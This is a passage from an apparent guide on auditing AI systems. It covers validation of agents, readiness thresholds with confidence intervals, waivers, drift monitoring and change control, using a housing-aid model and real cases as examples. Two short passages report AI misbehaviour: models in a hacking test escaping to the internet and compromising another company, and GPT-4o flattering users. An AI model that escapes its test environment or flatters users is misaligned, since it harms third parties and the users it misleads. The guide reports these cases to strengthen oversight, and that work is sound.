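The housing-aid model does one thing, so its tests can be fairly simple. An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, often by using other software. Suppose the office considers an agent that reads an application, looks up court records, asks the applicant for missing documents and drafts a decision. The draft could look reasonable even if the agent had read the court record of someone else with the same name.

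*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for agents in drug development, argues that validation should cover an agent's whole path as well as its final output. In one of its examples, an agent ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads what the trial needs, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past recruitment. But the handover between them leaves out the hospitals' current capacity, so the ranking is misleading.

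Small error rates also compound over tasks with many steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The framework has ten categories of evidence. Six would be familiar to an auditor of an ordinary model: the context of use, the allocation of responsibilities, the data, the validation plan, the test results and the monitoring plan. The other four matter much more for agents. A design specification lists the tools the agent may use and the actions it may not take. A logging specification sets out what the organisation must record to reconstruct each run, such as the sources the agent opened and the instructions it sent to other software. A register covers outside models, data sources and suppliers, any of which can change the agent's behaviour. The last category covers how an independent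 reviewer can see what the agent did and what information it had at the time.

VITAL is more specific than the validity case about what to log and control, but it gives less guidance on whether a measured target represents the real aim. An auditor of the housing agent would need both, because complete logs could show that the agent followed every rule even if it used a poor definition of urgency.

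Human review is part of the path too. A caseworker who sees only the draft decision cannot notice that the agent opened the wrong court record. To test the review, the auditor can plant such an error in a practice case and see whether the caseworker has the information, time and authority to catch it.

The test environment may need checking as well. Burugupalli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and compromised another company's infrastructure. They conclude that validation should cover the test environment, its network connections and its passwords.

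A representative test is harder to define when users can ask for almost anything. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and its average score measures performance on those tasks. Mukundan and colleagues point out that future requests depend on the users, the interface and the system's own earlier replies, so nobody can assume they will resemble the benchmark. Officials at the US standards institute NIST told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the services vary so much.

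Two studies that Mukundan and colleagues cite found problems that a good average would not show. In one, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with language models and others with their usual resources. The models did well when researchers tested them alone, but the people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than the others. In the other, researchers checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found false content in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential for harm was low. Neither study measures today's models, but an auditor can look for the same problems in a current system by testing it with its real users and counting omissions separately.

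Burugupalli and colleagues accept generic benchmarks for choosing between models, but want tests designed for the particular workflow before release. These should cover common cases, missing data, conflicting records and rare but serious failures. They should also be repeated, because an agent may take different steps each time. Results from another setting apply only if the system's configuration, data, permissions, workflow and acceptance criteria are similar enough. Giving the housing agent permission to send e-mails would therefore call for new tests, even if its model stayed the same.

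The amount of testing in VITAL depends on a risk score, which multiplies a rating of the agent's autonomy by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand and how much they could affect patients. An agent that helps design clinical trials scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, or "very high". The researchers also tried a smaller set of factors, which lowers the score to 17.6, or "high". They acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative. They developed the framework from 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts and applied it to four workflows as a demonstration, so it remains unproven that auditors who use it find more faults. Most of the researchers work for companies with an interest in such agents, including AstraZeneca and NVIDIA.

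Validation of an open-ended agent can still support a narrow claim, such as "with these tools and this version, the agent requested the right documents in 194 of 200 typical eviction cases, and staff caught five of the six errors." The housing office could then let the agent collect documents for eviction cases while caseworkers keep drafting the decisions.

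## What result was required before release?

Validation gives an organisation a result, such as a sensitivity of 92%, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough. A *readiness threshold* is the result a system must reach before the organisation releases it or widens its use. The threshold is set before the test, because an organisation that sets it afterwards can always choose one its system has already met.

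Suppose the supplier of the housing-aid model repairs the program that scans paper forms and retrains the model. The housing office must decide whether to switch to the new version, so it writes:

The new version must find at least 90% of all urgent applications, online or on paper. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach 90%. The office set this requirement on 2 March, before the test. The director of housing decides whether to release the new version.

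### The parts of a threshold

The statement has the six parts an auditor should look for: a metric (sensitivity), a value (90%), a population (all households that apply), an allowance for sampling error (the second sentence), the date the office set the requirement, and the person who decides. If a part is missing, someone can fill it in later to suit the result. Without a stated population, for example, the supplier could leave out paper forms again.

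One metric is rarely enough. Sensitivity ignores false alarms, so the office also limits those to 15 per 1,000 applications.

The organisation needs a reason for the value it requires. With 2,000 urgent applications a year, a sensitivity of 90% leaves 200 of them in the three-week queue. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many urgent applications caseworkers would miss if they sorted by hand, and on how much harm each missed case does. A statistician can work out the consequences of a threshold, but the office has to choose it. Under practices 3.2 and 3.6 of GAO's framework, the auditor asks who developed the metrics and how the organisation justified them. "The supplier's models usually score about 92%" would be a poor justification for 90%, because it doesn't consider what happens to the applicants.

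A threshold is stricter than a target. The office may hope to reach 95% next year, but missing that target would not stop a release. A threshold is also more specific than a general risk tolerance, such as "the city accepts very little risk of harm to vulnerable residents". Under practice 1.6, the auditor asks how far the organisation has defined its risk tolerance, but nobody can compare a test result with that statement until someone turns the statement into a number for this system.

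"Threshold" can also mean a setting inside a system. For example, the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, explains that the face-match threshold in face-search software specifies how similar two images must be before the software returns a match. The cut-off in the housing-aid model is another such setting. A readiness threshold, by contrast, limits how often the system may be wrong at whatever setting the organisation chooses. The auditor needs to know both, because the model's sensitivity may be very different at different cut-offs. Organisations may also set thresholds that trigger a stop after release, and developers of the most capable models set them for dangerous abilities.

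The main frameworks let each organisation set the result its system must reach. Article 9 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before a high-risk system goes on the market. OMB requires federal agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level", but does not define that level. The Federal Reserve's guidance refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds". The auditor therefore has to find the organisation's threshold before checking whether the system met it.

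### Whether 92% meets a requirement of 90%

The office tests the new version on recent applications, 200 of which are urgent. The model finds 184 of them, or 92%. Another 200 urgent applications would probably have given a slightly different figure, so this apparent pass may be due to chance in the choice of cases. The office therefore calculates a *confidence interval*, a range that allows for that chance. If the office repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true sensitivity.

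A common formula for the lower end, known as the Wilson lower bound, is:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of urgent applications the model found (0.92), n is the number of urgent applications (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The numerator is 0.8908 and the denominator is 1.0192, so the lower bound is 87.4%. The upper bound is 95.0%.

The model may well find more than 90% of urgent applications, but the test has not shown that it does. The auditor should record the requirement as "not shown to be met" rather than "failed". The test included only 200 urgent cases, so the model would have had to find 189 of them to pass.

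A larger test would narrow the interval. If the model still found 92% of urgent cases, the lower bound would reach 90% with about 865 urgent cases in the test. Because only 4% of applications are urgent, caseworkers would have to judge about 21,600 applications, roughly five months' worth, to find that many. Even then, a model with a true sensitivity of exactly 92% would pass only about half the time, since its score would be as likely to fall below 92% as above it. To give such a model a four-in-five chance of passing, the office would need about 1,700 urgent cases.

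The office could have chosen a threshold without allowing for sampling error. The model would then have passed with 92%, but a model with a true sensitivity of 88% would also pass more than a fifth of the time, by finding at least 180 of 200 urgent cases. An office could reasonably accept that risk for a low-stakes system, as long as it did so before seeing the result. It also has to choose z in advance. Some testers use 1.645, which gives 95% confidence in the lower bound alone. Here that would raise the lower bound to 88.3%, still short of 90%.

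The calculation accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the applications the model will handle and that the caseworkers judged them correctly. If the supplier took all 865 cases from one cold week in January, the interval could be wrong even though it would be narrow.

### Results for each group

The office's threshold applies to all households together, so the auditor also splits the 200 urgent cases by the language of the application:

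| Language | Urgent cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 153 of 160 | 95.6% | 91.2% to 97.9% |
| Other languages | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62.5% to 87.7% |
| All | 184 of 200 | 92.0% | 87.4% to 95.0% |

The model meets the 90% requirement for applications in English but clearly fails it for those in other languages. Even the upper end of the interval for other languages is below 90%, so a lack of data doesn't explain the shortfall. If the same proportions held all year, the model would miss about 90 of 400 urgent applications in other languages and about 70 of 1,600 in English.

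A larger test of the whole population might get the overall figure past 90% without helping the first group. A better response is to use the new version only for English applications while the supplier works on the rest. An expert at GAO's forum likewise suggested limiting a system's scope when there is too little confidence that it can achieve its goals.

The office should have set a requirement for each important group before the test. Adding one now changes the requirements after the result is known, although making them stricter is easier to defend than relaxing them. The office should record the change and the reason for it. It should also choose the groups for the next test in advance, because splitting the results in enough ways will turn up a group that does badly by chance.

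Small groups need extra cases. With only 40 urgent applications in other languages, the model would have to find all 40 for the lower bound to reach 90%. The office can oversample these applications, then weight the results when it calculates the overall figure.

### Testing for rare failures

Some failures are serious enough that the organisation wants them to be very rare. Suppose the system occasionally attaches one household's score to another's application. The office requires that this error affect fewer than 0.1% of applications, which would still allow up to 50 cases a year.

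If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. The office needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total. After 300 trials without a failure, it can conclude only that the rate is below 1%, or fewer than 500 applications a year.

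The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the testers would notice every failure. Suppose the supplier makes 3,000 trials by changing the name and address on 100 applications 30 times each. If the system handles all 30 copies of an application the same way, the test is only as informative as 100 trials, and supports a failure rate below about 3%. Changing the software halfway through would also break the assumptions, because the early trials would test a version that the office will not use.

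For some failures, 3,000 realistic trials would cost too much or take too long. GAO reports a suggestion from its forum that organisations could then rely less on the AI, supervise it more closely, or redesign it so that they can test it properly. The housing office could add a simple check that the application number on each score matches the one on the form. Testing that check is much easier than proving that the rest of the system never mixes up two households.

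### Did the requirement change after the result?

*Acceptance criteria* are all the conditions for release, including the readiness thresholds and yes-or-no conditions such as whether staff have completed their training. The auditor should ask for these criteria and four other records.

| Record | What it should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | All six parts of each threshold, with reasons | Someone edited the file after the test |
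| Results against each criterion | Met, failed or not shown, with the version and number of cases | The report covers only the criteria that the system met |
| Release decision | Signature, date, version and any conditions | The approver signed before the results arrived |
| Recorded dissent | Who objected, why, and who replied | A borderline result with no recorded objections |
| Waiver | The unmet requirement, reasons, extra safeguards and expiry date | The waiver has expired, or someone keeps renewing it |

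The most important test is to put the dates and versions in order. Suppose the acceptance criteria are dated 2 March, the results arrived on 16 March, and the director approved the release on 20 March. The dates appear to be in the right order, but the file's edit history shows that a project manager deleted the sentence about the confidence interval on 17 March and left the cover date unchanged. The new version of the system passes the edited requirement but fails the original. The auditor might also find that the test report covers version 5.0 while the director approved version 5.1.

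People can lower a requirement without editing it by dropping difficult cases from the test, switching to a metric on which the system scores higher, or repeating the test until the system passes. If the office made no allowance for sampling error, a model with a true sensitivity of 88% would have a more than 50% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh cases. The auditor should therefore ask for the log of every test run, including those left out of the final report.

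Some late changes are legitimate. For example, the caseworkers might discover that they had wrongly judged several test applications urgent. They should then check all the test applications, not just the ones the model missed, because correcting the misses alone can only improve the score. The person who decides on release should approve the correction in writing, and the report should give the result before and after it.

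### The US Department of Agriculture

An auditor may also find that an organisation put systems into use without a release decision. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses AI to identify supply chain risks, estimate corn and soybean yields and make recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026). The department requires every IT system to have an *authorisation to operate*, a senior official's formal decision to allow a system to run. On 12 May 2026, its inspector general reported that most of the department's AI lacked this authorisation.

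*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, covers the 82 operational uses in USDA's 2024 AI inventory. Inspectors found that 73 had gone into operation without authorisation and did not appear in the department's system for security records. Of the nine with an authorisation, two lacked required documents in that system, so seven of the 82 had both an authorisation and the required documents.

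The inspectors could not verify that the inventory was complete or accurate, because the department relied on the owners of AI uses to report them once a year. The 73 are therefore 89% of the uses that staff declared, and the number of undeclared uses is unknown. The inspectors also selected eight uses that looked potentially high-impact and asked for the department's assessments of them. The technology office had not performed or documented those assessments as required. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgment, the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem was among the other 74.

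To authorise a system, an official reviews a package of security documents, requests any changes and accepts the remaining operational risk. The authorisation is good evidence that a named person made a decision about a particular system on a particular date, but it does not establish that the AI is accurate. An official could properly authorise a crop-yield model that is well protected against hackers but overestimates every harvest by 20%. OMB treats accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate decision that does not replace the authorisation of the information system, and agencies need both where both apply.

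An authorisation may also predate the AI. If a supplier adds a chatbot to a records system after it was approved, the approving official will not have considered the chatbot. USDA's compliance plan for 2025 and 2026 included work to identify authorised systems that contain AI, so the department did not yet have a full list. An auditor should match each AI use to the system it runs on, then compare the date of the authorisation with the date the AI was added.

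A missing authorisation is also limited as evidence. The inspectors did not show that any of the 73 uses gave wrong answers or had leaked data. They concluded that the systems could be vulnerable because management had no assurance that security controls were in place. They attributed the gaps to a decision to put AI into use ahead of the controls. The technology office agreed with all four recommendations and set deadlines from June to December 2026. One measure is a checklist for IT purchases to confirm that each AI use is in the inventory and has an impact determination. The checklist should improve the inventory, but it could miss free tools that employees start using.

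### Waivers and early release

Refusing every system that misses its threshold can harm the people the threshold protects. On the test figures, the housing office's old version misses 300 urgent applications a year and the new one would miss about 160. If the office kept the old version for the five months it needs to collect 865 urgent cases, about 60 more urgent applications would go into the ordinary queue than with the new one. So the director may have good reason to release the new version even though it has not met the requirement.

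A *waiver* records such a decision. The director could approve the new version for all applications until 30 June, on condition that caseworkers read every unmarked application in a language other than English. That would be about 40 applications a day if a fifth of all applications are in other languages. The waiver leaves the 90% requirement in place and identifies who accepted the shortfall. After 30 June, the office must meet the requirement, use the new version for fewer applications or make a new decision.

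Under OMB's rules for federal agencies, the chief AI officer may not delegate the power to waive a minimum practice. The officer must reassess a waiver if the conditions of use change significantly, and may revoke it at any time. The yearly recertification described earlier is a check on old waivers, but an expiry date is safer because the waiver then ends unless someone renews it.

Agencies have rarely waived the minimum practices. After the 3 April 2026 deadline for these practices, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on what 28 agencies had done. Most did not mention waivers in their inventories. The Department of Energy waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

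Some agencies changed a system's category instead. The Department of Energy dropped the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in its April inventory, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change for a records-management system. The new labels may be correct, but an auditor should treat a reclassification near a deadline like a late change to a threshold, and ask who decided, when, and what they had learned about the system since the first classification.

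Comparing public statements with inventories can reveal other gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

A bank that uses a model before finishing its validation makes a similar decision, but has no result to compare with the threshold. The Federal Reserve's guidance sets no deadline for completing the validation, so the auditor should look for one in the bank's own approval. Without a deadline, the bank can keep citing "urgent business need" and never finish the work. The approval might, for example, allow an unvalidated credit model for 90 days and only for loans below $10,000.

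### Fixed numbers and judgment

There are good reasons not to base a release decision on a threshold alone. A threshold can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Under a simple 90% rule, a model that finds 179 of 200 cases fails, though it would pass if it found one more. Suppliers can also tune a model to a familiar test, so that its score rises faster than its performance in real use. A threshold also leaves out anything that nobody thought to measure.

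In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT service, that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' positive signals than to the testers' doubts, finished the release on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later.

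OpenAI already had safety tests that could block a release, but it had used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, so they were closer to targets than thresholds. After the rollback, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the other measurements looked good.

But pressure can also weaken judgment, as a British case suggests. Police forces use facial recognition software to compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the face-match threshold,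 which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The forces' complaint deserved an answer, because a search tool that rarely finds the right person is of little use. But the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct matches they lost, since some of the missing matches would have been wrong. To judge the trade-off, the council needed a maximum rate of false matches for each group and a minimum share of true matches, both set in advance. An auditor would ask for these limits and for the record of who reversed the decision and what evidence they had.

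The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later test reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person's photograph is in the database. This figure does not measure false matches. Wilding and Boffey reported that the same test found that, at certain settings, false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. They also reported that, as of November 2025, forces knew of no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Home Office said that, as a safeguard, trained staff check every possible match and look for other evidence. It also said it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups.

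That safeguard did not always work. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and that a few officers had relied too heavily on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. The UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

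An organisation can guard against both kinds of mistake by making it easier for people to stop a release on their own judgment than to permit one. A tester with a serious concern should be able to delay a system even if it has met every threshold, while releasing a system that has missed a threshold should require a waiver signed by someone who is not responsible for the delivery date. Mistaken concerns will sometimes delay a good system, so the person who raises a concern should also say what evidence would settle it. In the housing office, a caseworker who suspects that the new version misreads handwriting could ask for a test on 100 handwritten forms, and the director could set a deadline for the result.

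## How is the system watched after release?

A release test shows how one version of a system performed on one set of cases. After release, different people apply, staff redesign the form and the supplier retrains the model, so the test result gradually goes out of date. *Monitoring* means checking a system regularly while it is in use. The auditor asks whether the checks would reveal a serious failure, and whether anyone acted on the failures they did reveal.

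The housing office can watch the inputs to the model, its outputs, the outcomes for applicants, and changes to the system itself.

| What to watch | Example in the housing office | Main records | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applications in each language, on paper or with an empty field | Monitoring plan with an acceptable range, weekly data reports | Whether the model handles these applications correctly |
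| Outputs | Share of applications marked urgent | Score log, alert history | Errors that cancel out in the total |
| Outcomes | Urgent applications without a mark, homes lost during the wait | Random samples, complaints, incident reports | Harm that nobody samples or reports |
| Changes | New model version, cut-off or form field | Change log, version history, test results | Updates that the supplier does not announce |

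The office needs more than one of these checks. Suppose the model usually marks about 45 of the 1,000 weekly applications as urgent, but marks only 25 after the September redesign moves the eviction date to a field the model does not read. An alarm on outputs would go off within a week. But if the model missed 20 urgent applications and wrongly marked 20 others, the number of marks would stay the same, and only a check on outcomes would catch the failure. The alarm must also allow for the season, because urgent applications can rise from 4% to more than 10% of the total in a very cold week.

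### Data drift and model drift

GAO distinguishes two kinds of drift in its framework (practice 4.2). *Data drift* is a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with the training data, such as a rise in applications in other languages. *Model drift* is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the model's predictions.

Read literally, the second definition leaves out an important failure. The housing-aid model gives the same application the same score until someone alters the system, even if the correct answer changes. Suppose the city cuts the notice that landlords must give from 30 days to seven. A family that received notice yesterday can no longer wait three weeks for an answer, as it could have under the old rule, but the model still gives its application a low score.

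Researchers call this *concept drift*. According to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, changes in inputs or predictions may be harmless, while concept drift usually makes a model worse and is hard to detect. An auditor should therefore check what "no model drift" means in a report. If the office only compared this month's scores with last month's, it has not checked whether the scores are still right.

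### The monitoring plan and its records

GAO's practice 4.1 calls for monitoring a system as often as suits its use and the harm an error could do. Software that detects phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) needs frequent checks because the senders keep changing their tactics, while software that recognises images of an object may need fewer.

Under practice 4.2, the organisation writes down how much drift it will accept, based on the risks. It then records each deficiency, the correction and the correction's effect on the output (practice 4.3). A log entry that reads "model retrained, 3 October" is not enough, because it omits what was wrong and whether the retraining helped.

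The EU AI Act will require similar records for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. The system must log events automatically, and the provider must collect and analyse performance data, some of it from deployers, throughout the system's life. Ferrario explains that the plan for this *post-market monitoring* belongs in the technical documentation. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities.

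With a purchased model, the supplier and the buyer can each easily assume that the other is monitoring it. The supplier knows when it changes the model, but the housing office knows which families lost their homes. The Federal Reserve advises banks to monitor vendors' models themselves and compare the outputs with real outcomes. An auditor can ask both sides who reviews unmarked applications, and if each names the other, no one is reviewing them.

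### A shift just below the alarm level

Suppose a larger test confirms the group results from the release test, so the new version of the housing-aid model passes the overall requirement of 90%. The office stops its extra reading of unmarked applications in other languages and starts to monitor the mix of applications instead. It uses the *population stability index* (PSI), which measures how far the shares of different groups have moved:

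PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is common in banking, where outcomes take a long time to observe. A bank that expects five of 100 new borrowers to default within a year must wait a year to find out if it was right. In the meantime, it can use the index to check whether its new borrowers still resemble the ones whose data it used to build the model.

Over the next year, the housing office's mix changes:

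| Group | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, online | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| English, paper | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Other languages | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The office set its alarm at 0.25, and the index is below that, so the alarm does not go off.

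In the release test, the model found 95.6% of urgent applications in English and 77.5% of those in other languages. If urgency is equally common in both groups, the model now finds about 88% of all urgent applications (0.6 × 95.6% + 0.4 × 77.5%), which is below the requirement. It misses about 230 a year instead of 160, although nobody has changed it and it is no worse with either group.

Lowering the alarm level would not solve the problem, because the index does not measure whether the mix has moved towards cases that the model handles badly. Suppose other-language applications had instead fallen to 4% and online applications in English had risen to 66%. The index would be 0.30 and the alarm would sound, even though the model would find about 95% of urgent applications.

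A better alarm uses the results for each group. On these figures, the model's sensitivity falls below 90% once other-language applications exceed 31% of the total. If those applications replaced online applications in English, the index would then be only about 0.08, which counts as "no substantial change". The office can calculate the expected sensitivity every week from the current mix of applications and raise an alert when it falls below 90%. This takes almost no effort, but it assumes that the model's performance within each group has stayed the same, so the office must still check outcomes.

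### Choosing an indicator

The customary levels also ignore the sample size and the number of groups, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). With 1,000 applications a week in three groups, chance alone would push the index above about 0.006 in only one week in 20, so 0.24 is far too large to be random variation. Merging the two English groups would lower the index for the same shift to 0.20. If a new group appears, such as applications by phone, the index becomes infinite.

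A shift near the alarm level may also trigger the alarm in one sample but not in another. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), researchers simulated a shift with an average index above 0.25, but the index fell below that level in 27.5% of the samples.

When samples are large, standard significance tests can flag differences that hardly matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would reject the hypothesis that its customer mix is stable.

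Two measures in the paper do not depend on sample size in this way. One is the largest relative change in any group, which is 100% for the housing office because the share of other-language applications doubled. The other is a weighted average of *effect sizes*, which express each group's change relative to its expected variation. The researchers suggest treating a value above 0.1 as practically significant, and the housing office's value is 0.3. Both measures would have flagged the shift, but they would also flag large changes that improve the model's overall performance.

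Monitoring error directly avoids this, if the organisation can do it. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model for wireless networks. An alarm based on changes in the inputs went off in 38% of the periods when the model's errors had grown harmfully and in 31% of the harmless periods. An alarm based on estimated error went off in 82% of the harmful periods and 9% of the harmless ones. These rates may not carry over to housing applications, but the weakness of input-based alarms is more general. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that engineers rely on changes in inputs when outcomes are late or incomplete, even though these changes correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

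Input checks are still worth having because they are fast and cheap. The office can find an empty eviction-date field in a day, before any family loses its home. But the absence of an input alarm is not evidence that the model works.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Caseworkers open every marked application the same day, so they soon find the false alarms. Unmarked applications wait three weeks, and by then an urgent one may look like an ordinary case that went badly. The office could therefore have a long record of the model's false alarms and almost no record of its misses.

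Statisticians call a related problem *selective labels*, where an organisation learns the outcome only after one of its possible decisions. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases them. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) describes a milder version in basketball, where the league's reviews cover every foul that referees call in the period under review but only some of the moments when they call nothing.

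The office checks a weekly sample of unmarked applications to find these misses, but the sample may be too small to reveal a decline. About one unmarked application in 300 is urgent with the original mix of applications, and about one in 210 after the shift. If caseworkers read 50 a week, they would find on average about nine misses in a year before the shift and 12 or 13 after it. Chance could easily account for that difference, so the office could carry out the check correctly for a year without discovering that the model had fallen below its requirement.

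Misses are about five times as common among unmarked applications in other languages, so the office can learn more from the same work by concentrating on that group. If 40 of the 50 came from it, caseworkers would expect to find about 20 misses a year. The other ten should come from the remaining applications, in case the model starts to fail somewhere unexpected. To estimate the overall rate, the office must weight the results by each group's real share.

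A first round of checks can help decide which records to check next. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), researchers checked 350 records labelled by a language model and found 62 misses but only eight false positives. Their method then directed the next round to the records the model had not flagged.

If nobody has collected the outcomes, an auditor cannot reconstruct them from the model's outputs. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents, proposes a monitor that returns "cannot determine" when it has no outcomes for a required group. An auditor should likewise be willing to report that nobody knows how many urgent applications the model misses.

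### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal failures that the sample misses. For example, a family may tell the office that it waited three weeks despite an eviction date ten days away. The office should link the complaint to the application, its score and the model version, then check whether similar applications had the same problem.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence that the model works. Most applicants do not know that a model scored them, and a family that has just lost its home may not have time to complain. Staff also need a place to record AI as the cause of a problem. The patient-safety system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had no category for AI, so a search that found no AI incidents would have been weak evidence that none had occurred.

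A useful incident record covers what happened, when, which version was in use, who was affected, how staff found out and what they did. The auditor can compare these records with the complaints. If 30 families complained about long waits for urgent cases and the incident register contains two entries, the auditor asks who decided that the other 28 complaints were not incidents.

### From an alert to a correction

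An alert has little value unless it leads to a correction. Staff at the housing office answered eight of last year's nine alerts within the two days the plan allows. The auditor can trace all nine, but would need a random sample if the log held thousands.

Suppose one of the eight followed the redesign of the form on 7 September. The plan requires an alert if caseworkers find two or more urgent applications in the weekly sample of 50.

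| Step | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sample list, 21 September | Two of the 50 unmarked applications were urgent |
| Notice | E-mail log | The intake manager received the alert that day |
| Diagnosis | Incident record | The manager wrote "busy week" and closed the alert the next day |
| Correction | Change log | The supplier connected the new field on 2 November, after another alert |
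| Retest | Results file | Nobody tested the corrected system |
| People affected | Queue log | Nobody reread the unmarked applications from those eight weeks |

This alert counts as answered on time in the office's statistics. Yet the fault lasted six more weeks, and urgent applications stayed in the ordinary queue even after the supplier fixed it. An auditor who checked only response times would have missed both problems.

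The auditor should also trace some cases in the other direction, because a sample of alerts leaves out problems that triggered no alert. The auditor can pick a serious complaint or a risky change to the system and check whether any alert went off. If none did, the auditor asks whether the plan could have caught the problem.

### When an update makes a different system

The September fault began with a change that the office made to its own form. Under *change control*, someone assesses, approves, tests and records each change before it takes effect. The auditor picks changes from the log and checks for evidence of these steps, then compares the log with the system to find changes that nobody recorded. *FALC*, a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, notes that version histories and backups can reveal a system's state on a given date (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues,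 2026), which makes them good sources for this comparison.

Small losses in performance can add up over successive updates. Suppose the supplier may release an update if its sensitivity is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. Ten updates could each lose half a point and pass, and sensitivity would fall from 92% to 87%. The office should therefore compare each update with the version it originally approved. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a rule of this kind, which raises an alarm when performance falls more than a set margin below the original validation result.

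An update can change a system so much that its earlier assessment no longer applies. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

In Ferrario's example of a hospital triage system, the provider retrained the model overnight and also added fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. Clinicians noticed that the explanations had become circular and no longer helped them in talks with patients' families. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem, because accuracy stayed stable.

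Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety and other qualities into a single level, and reassessing the system when it drops to a lower level. This would avoid a full assessment after every small fluctuation. But a single level, like other combined scores, could hide a serious weakness, so separate limits for the worst errors are safer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise changes to a device in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. An auditor can then compare each update and its test results with the plan.

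The housing office could write such a plan into its contract. The supplier might be free to retrain the model on recent applications if the new version meets the requirement for each language group and the office receives the results ten days before release. A new input, such as credit records, would fall outside the plan and need a full assessment. The approach works best for narrow systems. Ferrario considers it practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, especially for generative AI.

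A plan also fails if the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, which is a particular risk when the model runs on the supplier's computers. Some suppliers offer both a fixed, dated version of a model and a name that always points to the newest version. A customer who uses that name can get a different model overnight.

To catch unannounced updates, the office can rerun the same 200 old applications every week and compare the scores. The set should include paper forms and applications in every common language, because an update may affect only some of them. A chat tool's replies can vary even without an update, so its users would have to run each test several times and compare error rates.

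### Rite Aid's facial recognition

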